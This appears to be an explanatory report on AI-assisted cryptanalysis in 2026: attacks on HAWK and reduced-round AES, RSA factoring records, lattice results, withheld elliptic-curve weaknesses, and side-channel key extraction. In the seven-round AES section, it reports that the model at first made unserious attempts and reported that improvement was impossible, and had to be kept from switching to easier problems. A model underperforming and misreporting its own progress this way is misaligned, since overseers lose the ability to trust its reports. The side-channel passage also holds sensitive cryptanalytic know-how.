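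Heartbleed was also much easier to exploit than any of these flaws. It affected about a sixth of secure websites in an ordinary configuration, and anyone on the internet could exploit it without intercepting a victim's traffic.

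## Published mathematical attacks found with AI

In 2026 language models found several mathematical weaknesses in cryptography, which require longer keys or a different algorithm rather than the library update that would fix a programming error. AI programming tools also helped people factor larger RSA numbers than anyone had factored before. None of the published results would let an attacker compute the private key of an ordinary website certificate.

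### What it means to weaken an algorithm

Cryptographers consider an algorithm weakened if an attack takes fewer steps than the best attack known before, even if it still takes far too many for anyone to carry out. An attack that cuts key strength from 128 bits to 118 reduces the work by a factor of 1,024, but a billion computers each doing a billion steps a second would still need about ten billion years to finish it.

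Researchers also attack algorithms that nobody uses, such as candidates for a future standard or weakened versions of real ciphers. Most ciphers scramble data by repeating the same operation, called a round, and each extra round makes the cipher harder to attack. Researchers remove rounds until they can attack what is left, which helps them gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Other results are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the work an attack takes grows as keys get longer. An asymptotic attack can be an advance and still be slower than the old attacks at every key size in use.

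### Neural networks before language models

In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to distinguish the output of Speck32/64, a small cipher, from random data. The network helped him recover keys from an 11-round version in roughly 2³⁸ steps, but the full cipher has 22 rounds. Two years later Benamira and colleagues worked out what the network had learned and wrote an ordinary program that distinguished the output about as well.

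The SALSA project, which began in 2022, applied transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to the learning with errors (LWE) problem. In LWE, an attacker tries to recover a list of secret numbers from many equations whose answers each contain a small random error. SALSA first solved small versions of the problem in which nearly all the secret numbers were zero. Later versions handled larger problems but still needed secrets made up mostly of zeros, unlike those in the post-quantum standards.

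Gohr and the SALSA researchers trained each network to find statistical patterns in one kind of data. A language model can instead read published research, propose an attack and write a program to test it.

### HAWK

In late July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK is a digital signature method that the US standards institute NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

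HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a rotated copy of a simple grid, and an attacker has to find the rotation. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the grid exactly onto itself, would make an attack possible. They had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's grid, but Mythos Preview found one.

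The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Anthropic describes this as halving the key strength, although 38 is somewhat more than half of 64. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove much of its appeal. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

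The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. It was supervised by one researcher with a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, who mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dropped the central idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. The model then wrote a program that ran the whole attack, so the researcher could check the result by watching the program recover a key.

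People have broken other candidates at this stage more thoroughly than HAWK, without AI. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's post-quantum programme. The HAWK result is more notable for being found quickly and with AI than for how much it weakened the scheme.

### Seven-round AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypts most web traffic once the browser and the server have agreed on a temporary key. Breaking AES would expose the traffic but would not reveal the website's private key. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of the standard ten.

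The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker computes a table of intermediate results in advance and later looks up values in it, which saves time but takes a lot of storage. In the previous best attack, one stage had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits.

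The attack builds on earlier research in which the victim must encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing with the same key. At a billion billion messages a second, this would take 1.3 million years, so even seven-round AES is safe in practice.

This search also cost about $100,000. The model's first attempts were not serious, and its reports described improvement as impossible. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, then sent three more substantive messages over the next few days, mainly to keep it from switching to easy problems or another cipher. None of the messages contained cryptography. Checking the result took much more human work. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack was correct, and the team spent several hundred hours checking it and writing it up.

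Anthropic reports two further attacks that are practical to run. One recovers keys from a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ steps. The other works on six rounds of the Serpent cipher. The full ciphers are much stronger, with 24 rounds for LEA and 32 for Serpent.

### RSA-260 and RSA-896

In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. RSA-250 was factored in February 2020. Nobody factored a larger number on the list until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits or 862 bits. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 sixteen days later. In November Lu factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

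#### How the sieve works

Both men used the number field sieve, the best known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. A small example, N = 1,649, shows the idea that it shares with several older methods:

1. Square 41 and divide by 1,649. The remainder is 32. For 43, the remainder is 200.
2. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is: 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
3. Multiply 41 by 43 and divide by 1,649. The remainder is 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
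4. Therefore 1,649 divides 114² − 80² = (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194.
5. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

For a number with hundreds of digits, the hard part is sieving, which means finding enough remainders that, like 32 and 200, have only small prime factors. Linear algebra then finds which of them to multiply to get a square. kjfriedo breaks down the computing time for the RSA-260 run in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sieving took 3,813 of about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), and linear algebra took 467. Most of the rest went on choosing polynomials that make useful remainders more common. The computing would have cost about $414,000 at market prices.

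#### What the AI did

The day after the announcement, Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had apparently not used AI. Lu corrected this in his technical account, published on 9 September, explaining that Devin, Cognition's AI programming agent, had helped write and optimise the code for graphics processors, tune the settings and organise the computation. Lu started from CADO-NFS, a free program used for the earlier records, and stresses that he found no new mathematical attack. He estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best methods publicly known before.

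In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) writes only that he factored the number "with Claude". According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, then ran it for ten days on up to 2,048 otherwise idle processors, using about 30 GPU-years. Claude thus helped program a known factoring method.

A rough comparison suggests that the tenfold saving is about right. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing. RSA-250 took 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, so RSA-260 would have taken about 8,100. At an assumed four cents an hour per core, that would have cost $2.8 million, about seven times as much as Lu's run. But the saving reflects both AI programming and a switch to graphics processors. Human programmers could also have adapted the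 software for graphics processors, and nobody has measured how long they would have needed.

#### From 896 bits to 2,048

The work that the sieve needs to factor a number n grows roughly as

exp(1.923 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e to the power x. The usual RSA key on the web has 2,048 bits, so ln n is 2,048 × 0.693, or about 1,420. The cube root of that is 11.24. The logarithm of 1,420 is 7.26, which gives 3.75 when raised to the power 2/3. Multiplying 1.923 × 11.24 × 3.75 gives an exponent of about 81.0. The other rows follow in the same way.

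| Number to factor | ln n | Exponent | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 (862 bits) | 597 | 55.78 | 0.38 |
| RSA-896 | 621 | 56.74 | 1 |
| 1024-bit key | 710 | 60.14 | 30 |
| 2048-bit key | 1,420 | 81.02 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Factoring a 2048-bit key therefore takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, gives the same figure. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the ratios are approximate, but they agree fairly well with other evidence. The formula predicts that RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and factoring it took about 2.2 times as much processor time. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits. By the formula, a 2048-bit key is 36 bits stronger, which makes 110 bits, close to the 112 that NIST assigns to keys of that size.

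At the prices Lu used, RSA-896 would have cost about $0.9 million to factor, and a 1024-bit key would cost about $28 million. A 2048-bit key would cost $32 quadrillion, more than 200 times the world's annual economic output. With another tenfold saving, an attacker who can afford to factor an 896-bit number could factor one only about 85 bits longer for the same money.

CAs must reject website keys shorter than 2,048 bits, so these records do not threaten any current website certificate. Some older systems still use 1024-bit keys, though. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor such keys and also cut the cost of forging signatures. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. A government would be most likely to pay to factor a 1024-bit key, and it would have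 a particular target, such as encrypted traffic it recorded years ago or an old device that cannot be updated.

#### Proofs that do not speed up factoring

Two other results from autumn 2026 sound more alarming than the records. In practice the number field sieve runs as fast as the formula predicts, but nobody had proved that it always does. On 25 November Google published papers by Cogentic, a system of AI agents. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that one of them proves a running time of this kind for every whole number, without unproven assumptions. The best earlier proven result, from 1992, had ln n to the power 1/2 where the formula above has 1/3, which makes the work grow much faster. People wrote only the initial prompt.

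Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the hardware wallet company Ledger, says the papers contain no faster attack and do not change the basis for recommended key lengths, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). Attackers were already using the sieve without a proof.

The same applies to *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rousseau, 2026), which proved a weaker guarantee a month earlier for an algorithm that makes no random choices. A computer checked the proof, which runs to about 35,000 lines. The guarantee is much better than the previous best for such algorithms, about N^(1/5) steps, but the sieve is already faster in practice than either guarantee.

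### The lattice papers of 30 November 2026

Anthropic's most recent results concern the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a temporary key, and ML-DSA, which they use to make signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, while ML-DSA is only beginning to appear in software and certificate signing. An attack on ML-KEM would expose traffic, but attackers could get a signing key only by attacking ML-DSA.

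Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps keys small and computation fast. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might exploit this pattern, but the best practical attacks don't use it. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found an attack that exploits the pattern but would require a future quantum computer.

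Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack quasi-polynomial. If n is the size of each structured component, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(c log₂ n) = 2^(c (log₂ n)²)

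where c does not depend on n. Under an ordinary exponential attack, doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the strength in bits. Under the new attack the exponent rises only from 64c to 81c, or by about a quarter, because log₂ n goes from 8 to 9. For very large n, the new attack must therefore win.

At the sizes in use, the amount of computation needed depends on c and on factors that the formula leaves out. At n = 256, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1, which would be a disaster, and 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, and calls the scale "galactic". The older attacks need vastly less computation than this, though they are also out of reach. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 in every version. Their stronger versions use more components instead, which greatly increases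 the computation the new attack needs.

Anthropic found no better attacks that run on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. It also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices. These run on ordinary computers, and the computation they need grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. They are separate from Anthropic's papers and use another AI result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. CIRG doesn't estimate what these attacks would cost in practice.

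Ryan advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change is riskier than the attack. CIRG recommends continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. But it expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and suggests choosing the highest security level each application can support.

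### Cheaper research and the price of a key

| Target | Gain | Reported cost | Human share | Why keys in use are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps cut to 2³⁸ | About $100,000 | Project management | Nobody had deployed HAWK |
| AES-128 with 7 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster | About $100,000 for the model | A few prompts; several hundred hours of checking and writing | Full cipher has 10 rounds |
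| RSA-260 | Sieving about ten times cheaper | About $414,000 of computing | Lu ran the project with AI agents | Website keys have at least 2,048 bits |
| RSA-896 | Largest RSA number factored | About 30 GPU-years | Weis ran the project with Claude | Website keys have at least 2,048 bits |
| Structured lattices | Quantum attack that wins at huge sizes | No figure from CIRG | No figure from CIRG | Cost far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations |

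The first three results are good evidence that AI has made cryptanalytic research cheaper. A model found an attack on HAWK that two years of expert review had missed, and the work cost roughly $100,000, about what an American university pays to employ one junior researcher for a year. The supervisor did not need to know the field, so many more people could now attempt such work.

It is harder to tell how much cheaper AI makes finding attacks. HAWK's reviewers did not record their hours, and they had many other candidates to examine. Anthropic's account of the HAWK and AES attacks also does not list the algorithms on which the model found nothing, so the average cost per discovery may be well above $100,000. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

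For an attacker, research is only part of the price. If finding a method costs R, the computing for each key costs W, and the attacker uses the method on m keys, each key costs

R/m + W

If AI cut R from $1 million to $100,000, the total for a 2048-bit RSA key would barely change, because W would still be about $32 quadrillion. Cheaper research matters only if it leads to a method that lowers W to an amount an attacker can pay. None of the published methods does this for the keys in current website certificates. The factoring work does reduce W for 1024-bit RSA keys, which some private systems may still use in their own certificates.

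If somebody finds such a method, W falls for every key of that type at once, and the cost of the search hardly matters. More searches make a discovery more likely, but the published results are too few and too selective for us to estimate how likely, and they may not include the strongest attacks. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 the two companies confirmed they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on and were withholding the methods.

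## Warnings and industry claims without public evidence

In the first week of December 2026, the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in current use, and Google announced that Chrome would soon reject a common type of CA key. The companies have not published the weaknesses, so outsiders have to judge how serious they are from the wording of official statements and from what informed organisations did next.

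### From rumour to confirmation

By late November, rumours were spreading online that AI had made breakthroughs in breaking encryption. CIRG, the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, formed amid these rumours. Otto (2026) noted on 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

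On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government systems and intercepts foreign communications, told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA cited "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" in its press release, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). AI companies had reported these discoveries to the government, but the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

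*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also urged a faster move. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle did the same in a joint statement. British officials then confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, but saw "no immediate threat".

The changes affecting certificates came on 3 December. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting CA keys on P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, from 15 March 2027. Any website with such a key in its trust chain will need a new certificate, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Mozilla said it would also move away from P-256, but made a less firm commitment. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026)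 reports that Cloudflare brought its full migration forward from 2029 to the end of 2027. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February 2027.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had made the discoveries. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months, while testing unreleased models", and had reported them to the US government.

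### What the companies disclosed and what they withheld

| Question | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected? | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The algorithm |
| What is wrong with it? | A weakness in the underlying mathematics | The method of attack |
| How serious is it? | No immediate threat to the public | How far key strength falls, and the cost of an attack |
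| What did AI do? | The weaknesses came up in tests of unreleased models | How much of the work the models did |
| When did they find it? | In recent months | The exact timelines |
| What is unaffected? | NIST's post-quantum standards | Whether any older method is safe |

According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Some early news coverage had wrongly linked the NSA's warning to the papers because they came out two days before it. The weaknesses are mathematical, so users will need longer keys or another algorithm.

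"No immediate threat to the public" is a narrow assurance. An attack that cost $100 million per key would not threaten ordinary people's bank accounts, but an intelligence agency might well pay that much to read a foreign ministry's messages. The German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes Dennis Jackson and John Schanck, cryptographers at Mozilla, as expecting that well-funded states could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. They understand that somebody has made a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. But nobody has told Mozilla what the discovery is, so they are judging as informed outsiders.

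The two companies wrote only that their researchers found the withheld weaknesses while testing models, without saying how much of the work AI did. For the attack on HAWK, Anthropic reported the model's running time, its cost and how much the supervising researcher knew about the field. If a model found the withheld weaknesses almost by itself, many more people could soon make such discoveries, but if experts used a model to check their own ideas, attackers would still need rare experts.

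### Which keys are probably affected

Within hours of the NSA's warning, cryptography engineers began trying to work out which algorithm was affected. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves include P-256, which many websites and CAs use for signatures, and Curve25519, which browsers and servers often use to agree on a temporary key. Valsorda thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be acceptable for now.

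Valsorda's main clue is that the NSA still lets systems that can't yet use post-quantum methods fall back on the strongest older ones, such as P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The anonymous website *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026) adds that the NSA singles out elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 for removal. If the NSA had learned of an attack on elliptic curves of every size, it would hardly recommend P-384, even as a stopgap.

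The list may simply repeat an old rule, though. The NSA's fallback methods come from its 2015 list of approved algorithms, which already left out P-256. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the methods the NSA now wants removed was approved for national security systems anyway, and that the NSA does not call them broken or weakened.

Google's decision is harder to explain that way. Against the best published attacks, a P-256 key has about 128 bits of strength and a 2048-bit RSA key only about 112. If Google had only wanted to remove the weakest CA keys, it would have started with RSA. Instead, Chrome will reject P-256 CA keys, while websites can still get replacement certificates from a CA with a 2048-bit RSA key, although Google would prefer a stronger one. Fear of quantum computers doesn't explain the choice either. A quantum computer would probably break P-256 before RSA, but it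 would break P-384, which Google accepts as a replacement, not long after P-256.

Google may have started with the easier change because rejecting RSA keys might disrupt many more websites. Still, P-256 is the best guess from the public evidence. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, also cites a *Financial Times* report that the discovery does not affect RSA.

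Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gave broader advice. He wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Prince presumably knows more than Valsorda, but he was telling people what to replace, and the post-quantum standards replace both methods whichever one has the weakness. His advice is therefore weak evidence that anyone has a new attack on RSA.

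### Why the public evidence gives no price

Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, passes on a rumour that an elliptic curve of n bits has a strength of n/3 bits instead of n/2. If so, the strength of P-256 would fall from 128 bits to about 85, and that of P-384 would fall from 192 to 128, about the strength P-256 was believed to have. That would fit the NSA's advice, but nobody has confirmed the rumour, and whoever started it could have worked backwards from that advice.

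The next table shows how long it would take to break a P-256 key at different security strengths, assuming a billion computers that each do a billion steps a second.

| Strength of P-256 | Time to compute one private key |
|---|---|
| 128 bits (best published attack) | 11 trillion years |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years |
| 85 bits (the rumour) | About 15 months |
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |

Any of the last three rows would count as a weakness in the underlying mathematics. The 64-bit row is hard to reconcile with the assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. The other two are compatible with it, although one attack takes more than 30,000 times as long as the other. The figure of a billion computers is only for comparison. Specialised chips would do many more steps a second than the machines assumed here, so a rich state might be able to break an 85-bit key, but it would need about 33,000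 times as much hardware to break a 100-bit key in the same time.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, makes the same point without numbers. Neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the discoveries only weaken assumptions about an algorithm or break it completely. The cost per key is R/m + W, where R is the cost of finding a method, m is the number of keys attacked and W is the cost of computing each key. The public knows neither R nor W. Even if both were known, they would not cover the whole attack, because an attacker who computed a CA's key would still have to pay for the rest of the compromise, such as a position on the network path and a way around CT.

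### What fast migration is evidence of

Organisations don't usually replace keys and rebuild systems in a hurry without a reason, so their conduct is evidence about what they know. This evidence is most useful when an organisation had the information and bore the expense or disruption of acting on it.

| Organisation | What it did | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027 | They made the discoveries |
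| NSA | Told national security systems to speed up at once | The companies reported to the US government |
| Cloudflare | Moved its deadline from 2029 to the end of 2027 | Briefed, according to Prince |
| Google | Set a date for Chrome to reject P-256 CA keys | Its announcement does not mention the discoveries |
| Mozilla | Announced a move away from P-256 | Nobody had shared the discovery with it |

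Anthropic and OpenAI provide the best evidence in the table, because they know the attack and are changing their own systems. Not every row is a separate confirmation. Mozilla was reacting to what others had announced, so its plans aren't further evidence of the discovery. Google signed the industry statement and linked to the NSA's guidance in its Chrome announcement, but neither action shows what Google had learned privately.

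Some of the urgency predates the discoveries. Google had recommended in March that organisations complete the migration by 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and the NSA issued its warning 30 days before that date (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The evidence is therefore the change in schedule, which was about two years for Cloudflare.

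The kind of cryptography they are replacing matters too. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once an attack becomes affordable, so it makes sense to replace the method for agreeing on temporary keys long before anyone can break it. About 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use a post-quantum method for this, according to GeekRadar. There is less reason to rush to replace signing keys unless somebody might be able to compute them soon, because an attacker who forges a certificate in 2035 can't use it to intercept a connection made in 2027. Valsorda writes that post-quantum signatures went from "a later thing to a now thing".

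Chrome's deadline fits that reading. A website certificate issued in early December 2026 can last until late June 2027. Google could have rejected only new certificates from P-256 CAs and let the old ones expire. Its 15 March deadline finishes the change about three months sooner but forces some website owners to replace working certificates.

But three months' notice also suggests that Google doesn't expect forged certificates this winter. Chrome's team blocked eMudhra's six website CAs within 100 minutes of receiving proof that somebody had computed eMudhra's private keys, but it allowed 102 days for P-256. Google might have accepted some risk because blocking every P-256 CA overnight would have cut off many more websites, but the delay would have been a strange choice if anyone could compute a P-256 CA's private key cheaply.

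Google also set a firm deadline only for CA keys and encouraged website owners to replace their own P-256 keys. This would be consistent with keys being very expensive to compute, because an attacker who could afford only a few would choose CA keys, which can sign for any domain. But Google may simply have found it easier to deal with a small number of CAs than with millions of websites.

An organisation may hurry to migrate even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. If moving early costs an extra $20 million and a successful attack would cost $10 billion, the organisation should move early if doing so lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. It pays extra only for the rush, because quantum computers would eventually force the same migration. The conduct of the informed organisations is therefore good evidence that they take the discovery seriously, but it would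 make sense whether an attack costs a million dollars per key or more than anyone can yet afford.

The price of Bitcoin is a much poorer signal, because most traders had read the same announcements as everyone else. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that its price was at a two-year low the day after the NSA's warning.

### Secrecy and outside review

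Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories in other countries are also advancing quickly. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Publishing the method would cut R to almost nothing for every attacker. wolfSSL's developers could release a patch 13 days after learning of a flaw, but replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime.

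The joint statement names one cryptographer, the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports testing models for their ability to break cryptography, but not keeping the results secret, since secrecy would only delay adversaries who will find the attack anyway. The companies name no cryptographer who endorses withholding the method.

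That time may be short. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, much as different searchers kept finding the same flaws in OpenSSL. The announcements also help rivals decide where to look. Before December, a research team might have spent months on elliptic curves without knowing whether there was anything to find. Now it knows that an attack on some widely used algorithm exists, and Chrome's choice of P-256 suggests which one.

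The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) offers an alternative to both secrecy and full publication. It lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego, who advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. Anthropic consulted several of them before it published the lattice papers. For the withheld weaknesses, the two companies mention consulting only the US government. CIRG had formed before the companies confirmed that they had a method, and its offer does not require them to publish it.

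Outside experts could check whether the attack works and what it would cost. Mistakes in this kind of work are hard to spot. Two Anthropic researchers, for example, needed nearly a month to be confident in the attack on seven-round AES. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is somewhat reassuring, but they have not disclosed whether they found the same one, so one finding may not replicate the other.

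Other organisations also need to know what to replace first. Jackson and Schanck have to protect Firefox's users without knowing which attack they are defending against. Valsorda calls the NSA's advice frustratingly hard to interpret, but he does not ask for the method. Johnson describes speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

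Much of this confusion would disappear if the companies published the name of the algorithm and an independent estimate of its remaining strength. Website owners would learn much more from this than attackers, who can already guess most of it from Chrome's decision. If the attack is practical, the companies could prove it without revealing how it works. Wayne, who reported eMudhra's weak keys, did this by signing a message with each key. If the attack is still too expensive to run, the companies could recover a shorter key that the published methods cannot.

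Telling only governments creates a problem, because the NSA wants to read other people's traffic as well as protect its own. Wang has no direct evidence but suspects that the agency has known of an expensive attack on 256-bit curves since 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its approved list, and that it is warning people now because AI has made the secret impossible to keep. The dates fit this theory, but an agency that protects top-secret information for decades would prefer longer keys even if it knew of no attack.

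### Warnings from companies that sell protection

Security companies were quick to use the NSA's announcement. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of Keyfactor, told Otto that it was "the latest reason for organizations to start PQC migration now". Keyfactor sells software for issuing and managing certificates, which organisations need for such a migration. Hickman sensibly advises organisations to find out where they use cryptography and plan how to replace it, and the NSA gives much the same advice. But he offers no data on attacks, and his comments add nothing to the evidence that AI has made keys easier to compute.

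Cloudflare also sells security services, so Prince's warning serves his company's interests. It deserves more weight than Hickman's because Prince says he was briefed and Cloudflare has changed its own deadlines. But he hasn't published anything that would let others estimate a cost.

CAs have a similar interest when they warn of AI-driven attacks on their industry, because customers who worry about certificates may buy more services to manage them. A CA's count of attacks would be useful evidence if the CA explained how it knew that AI was involved and how many similar attacks it had seen before. Without those details, "AI-driven" could describe anything from an agent that broke into a network to a well-written phishing email. None of the cases published so far documents an attacker using AI to reach a CA's signing system, so they give such claims little support.

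Clients should ask consultancies that warn of AI "recovering private keys" which keys they mean and how AI would recover them. An ordinary scanner can find a leaked key without AI, but computing a 2048-bit RSA private key by any published method is too expensive for anyone, even with AI. A consultancy that sells audits or migration plans can describe both as key recovery, and a client who doesn't ask may pay for new algorithms when the actual problem is a key file on GitHub.

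## Laboratory studies that read keys from power use and radio emissions

Even a strong key in hardware can leak, because the power a chip uses and the radio signals it emits depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. Spies exploited such leaks, called side channels, long before researchers published anything about them. According to the lecture slides *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, MI5 worked out the rotor positions of the Egyptian embassy's cipher machine in 1965 by placing a microphone near it. Academic work on leaks through power use dates from 1999, and researchers began using neural networks in this work around 2016.

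### Why power use depends on the key

A chip stores numbers as ones and zeros and uses power when they change. One standard model in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) relates power use to a number's Hamming weight, which is how many ones it contains. In binary, 7 is 00000111 and has a weight of three, while 8 is 00001000 and has a weight of one. The difference in power use is tiny, and a single recording, called a trace, usually contains far more noise than signal.

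Most laboratory studies attack AES, the cipher that encrypts web traffic, though the same principle applies to the private keys behind certificates. AES first combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a public table. An attacker who knows the messages can try all 256 values of one key byte. For each value, the attacker calculates which numbers the chip would have processed and how much power it should have used, then checks how well these predictions match the traces. This method is called correlation analysis. The attacker can test the 16 bytes of an AES-128 key one at a time, which takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

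Chip designers have two common defences. Masking combines each sensitive number with a fresh random one, so the attacker has to find and combine at least two moments in the trace to learn anything. Shuffling randomises the order in which the chip processes the bytes, so the attacker doesn't know which moment belongs to which byte.

### How a neural network adds up weak evidence

Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* explains that in a profiled attack, the attacker has a second device of the same kind as the victim's and knows its keys. The attacker records tens of thousands of traces on this device and labels each one with the number the chip was processing. A neural network then learns to estimate the probability of each of the 256 possible numbers from a trace alone. The attacker applies the trained network to traces from the victim's device, whose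 key is unknown.

The network can be wrong about nearly every trace and still reveal the key. Suppose that each trace makes the true value of a key byte 1.1 times as likely as any wrong value. The evidence multiplies, so after n traces the true value is 1.1ⁿ times as likely as each of the 255 wrong ones, and its probability is

1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 255)

| Traces | Advantage over each wrong value | Probability of the true value |
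|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 50 | 117 | 32% |
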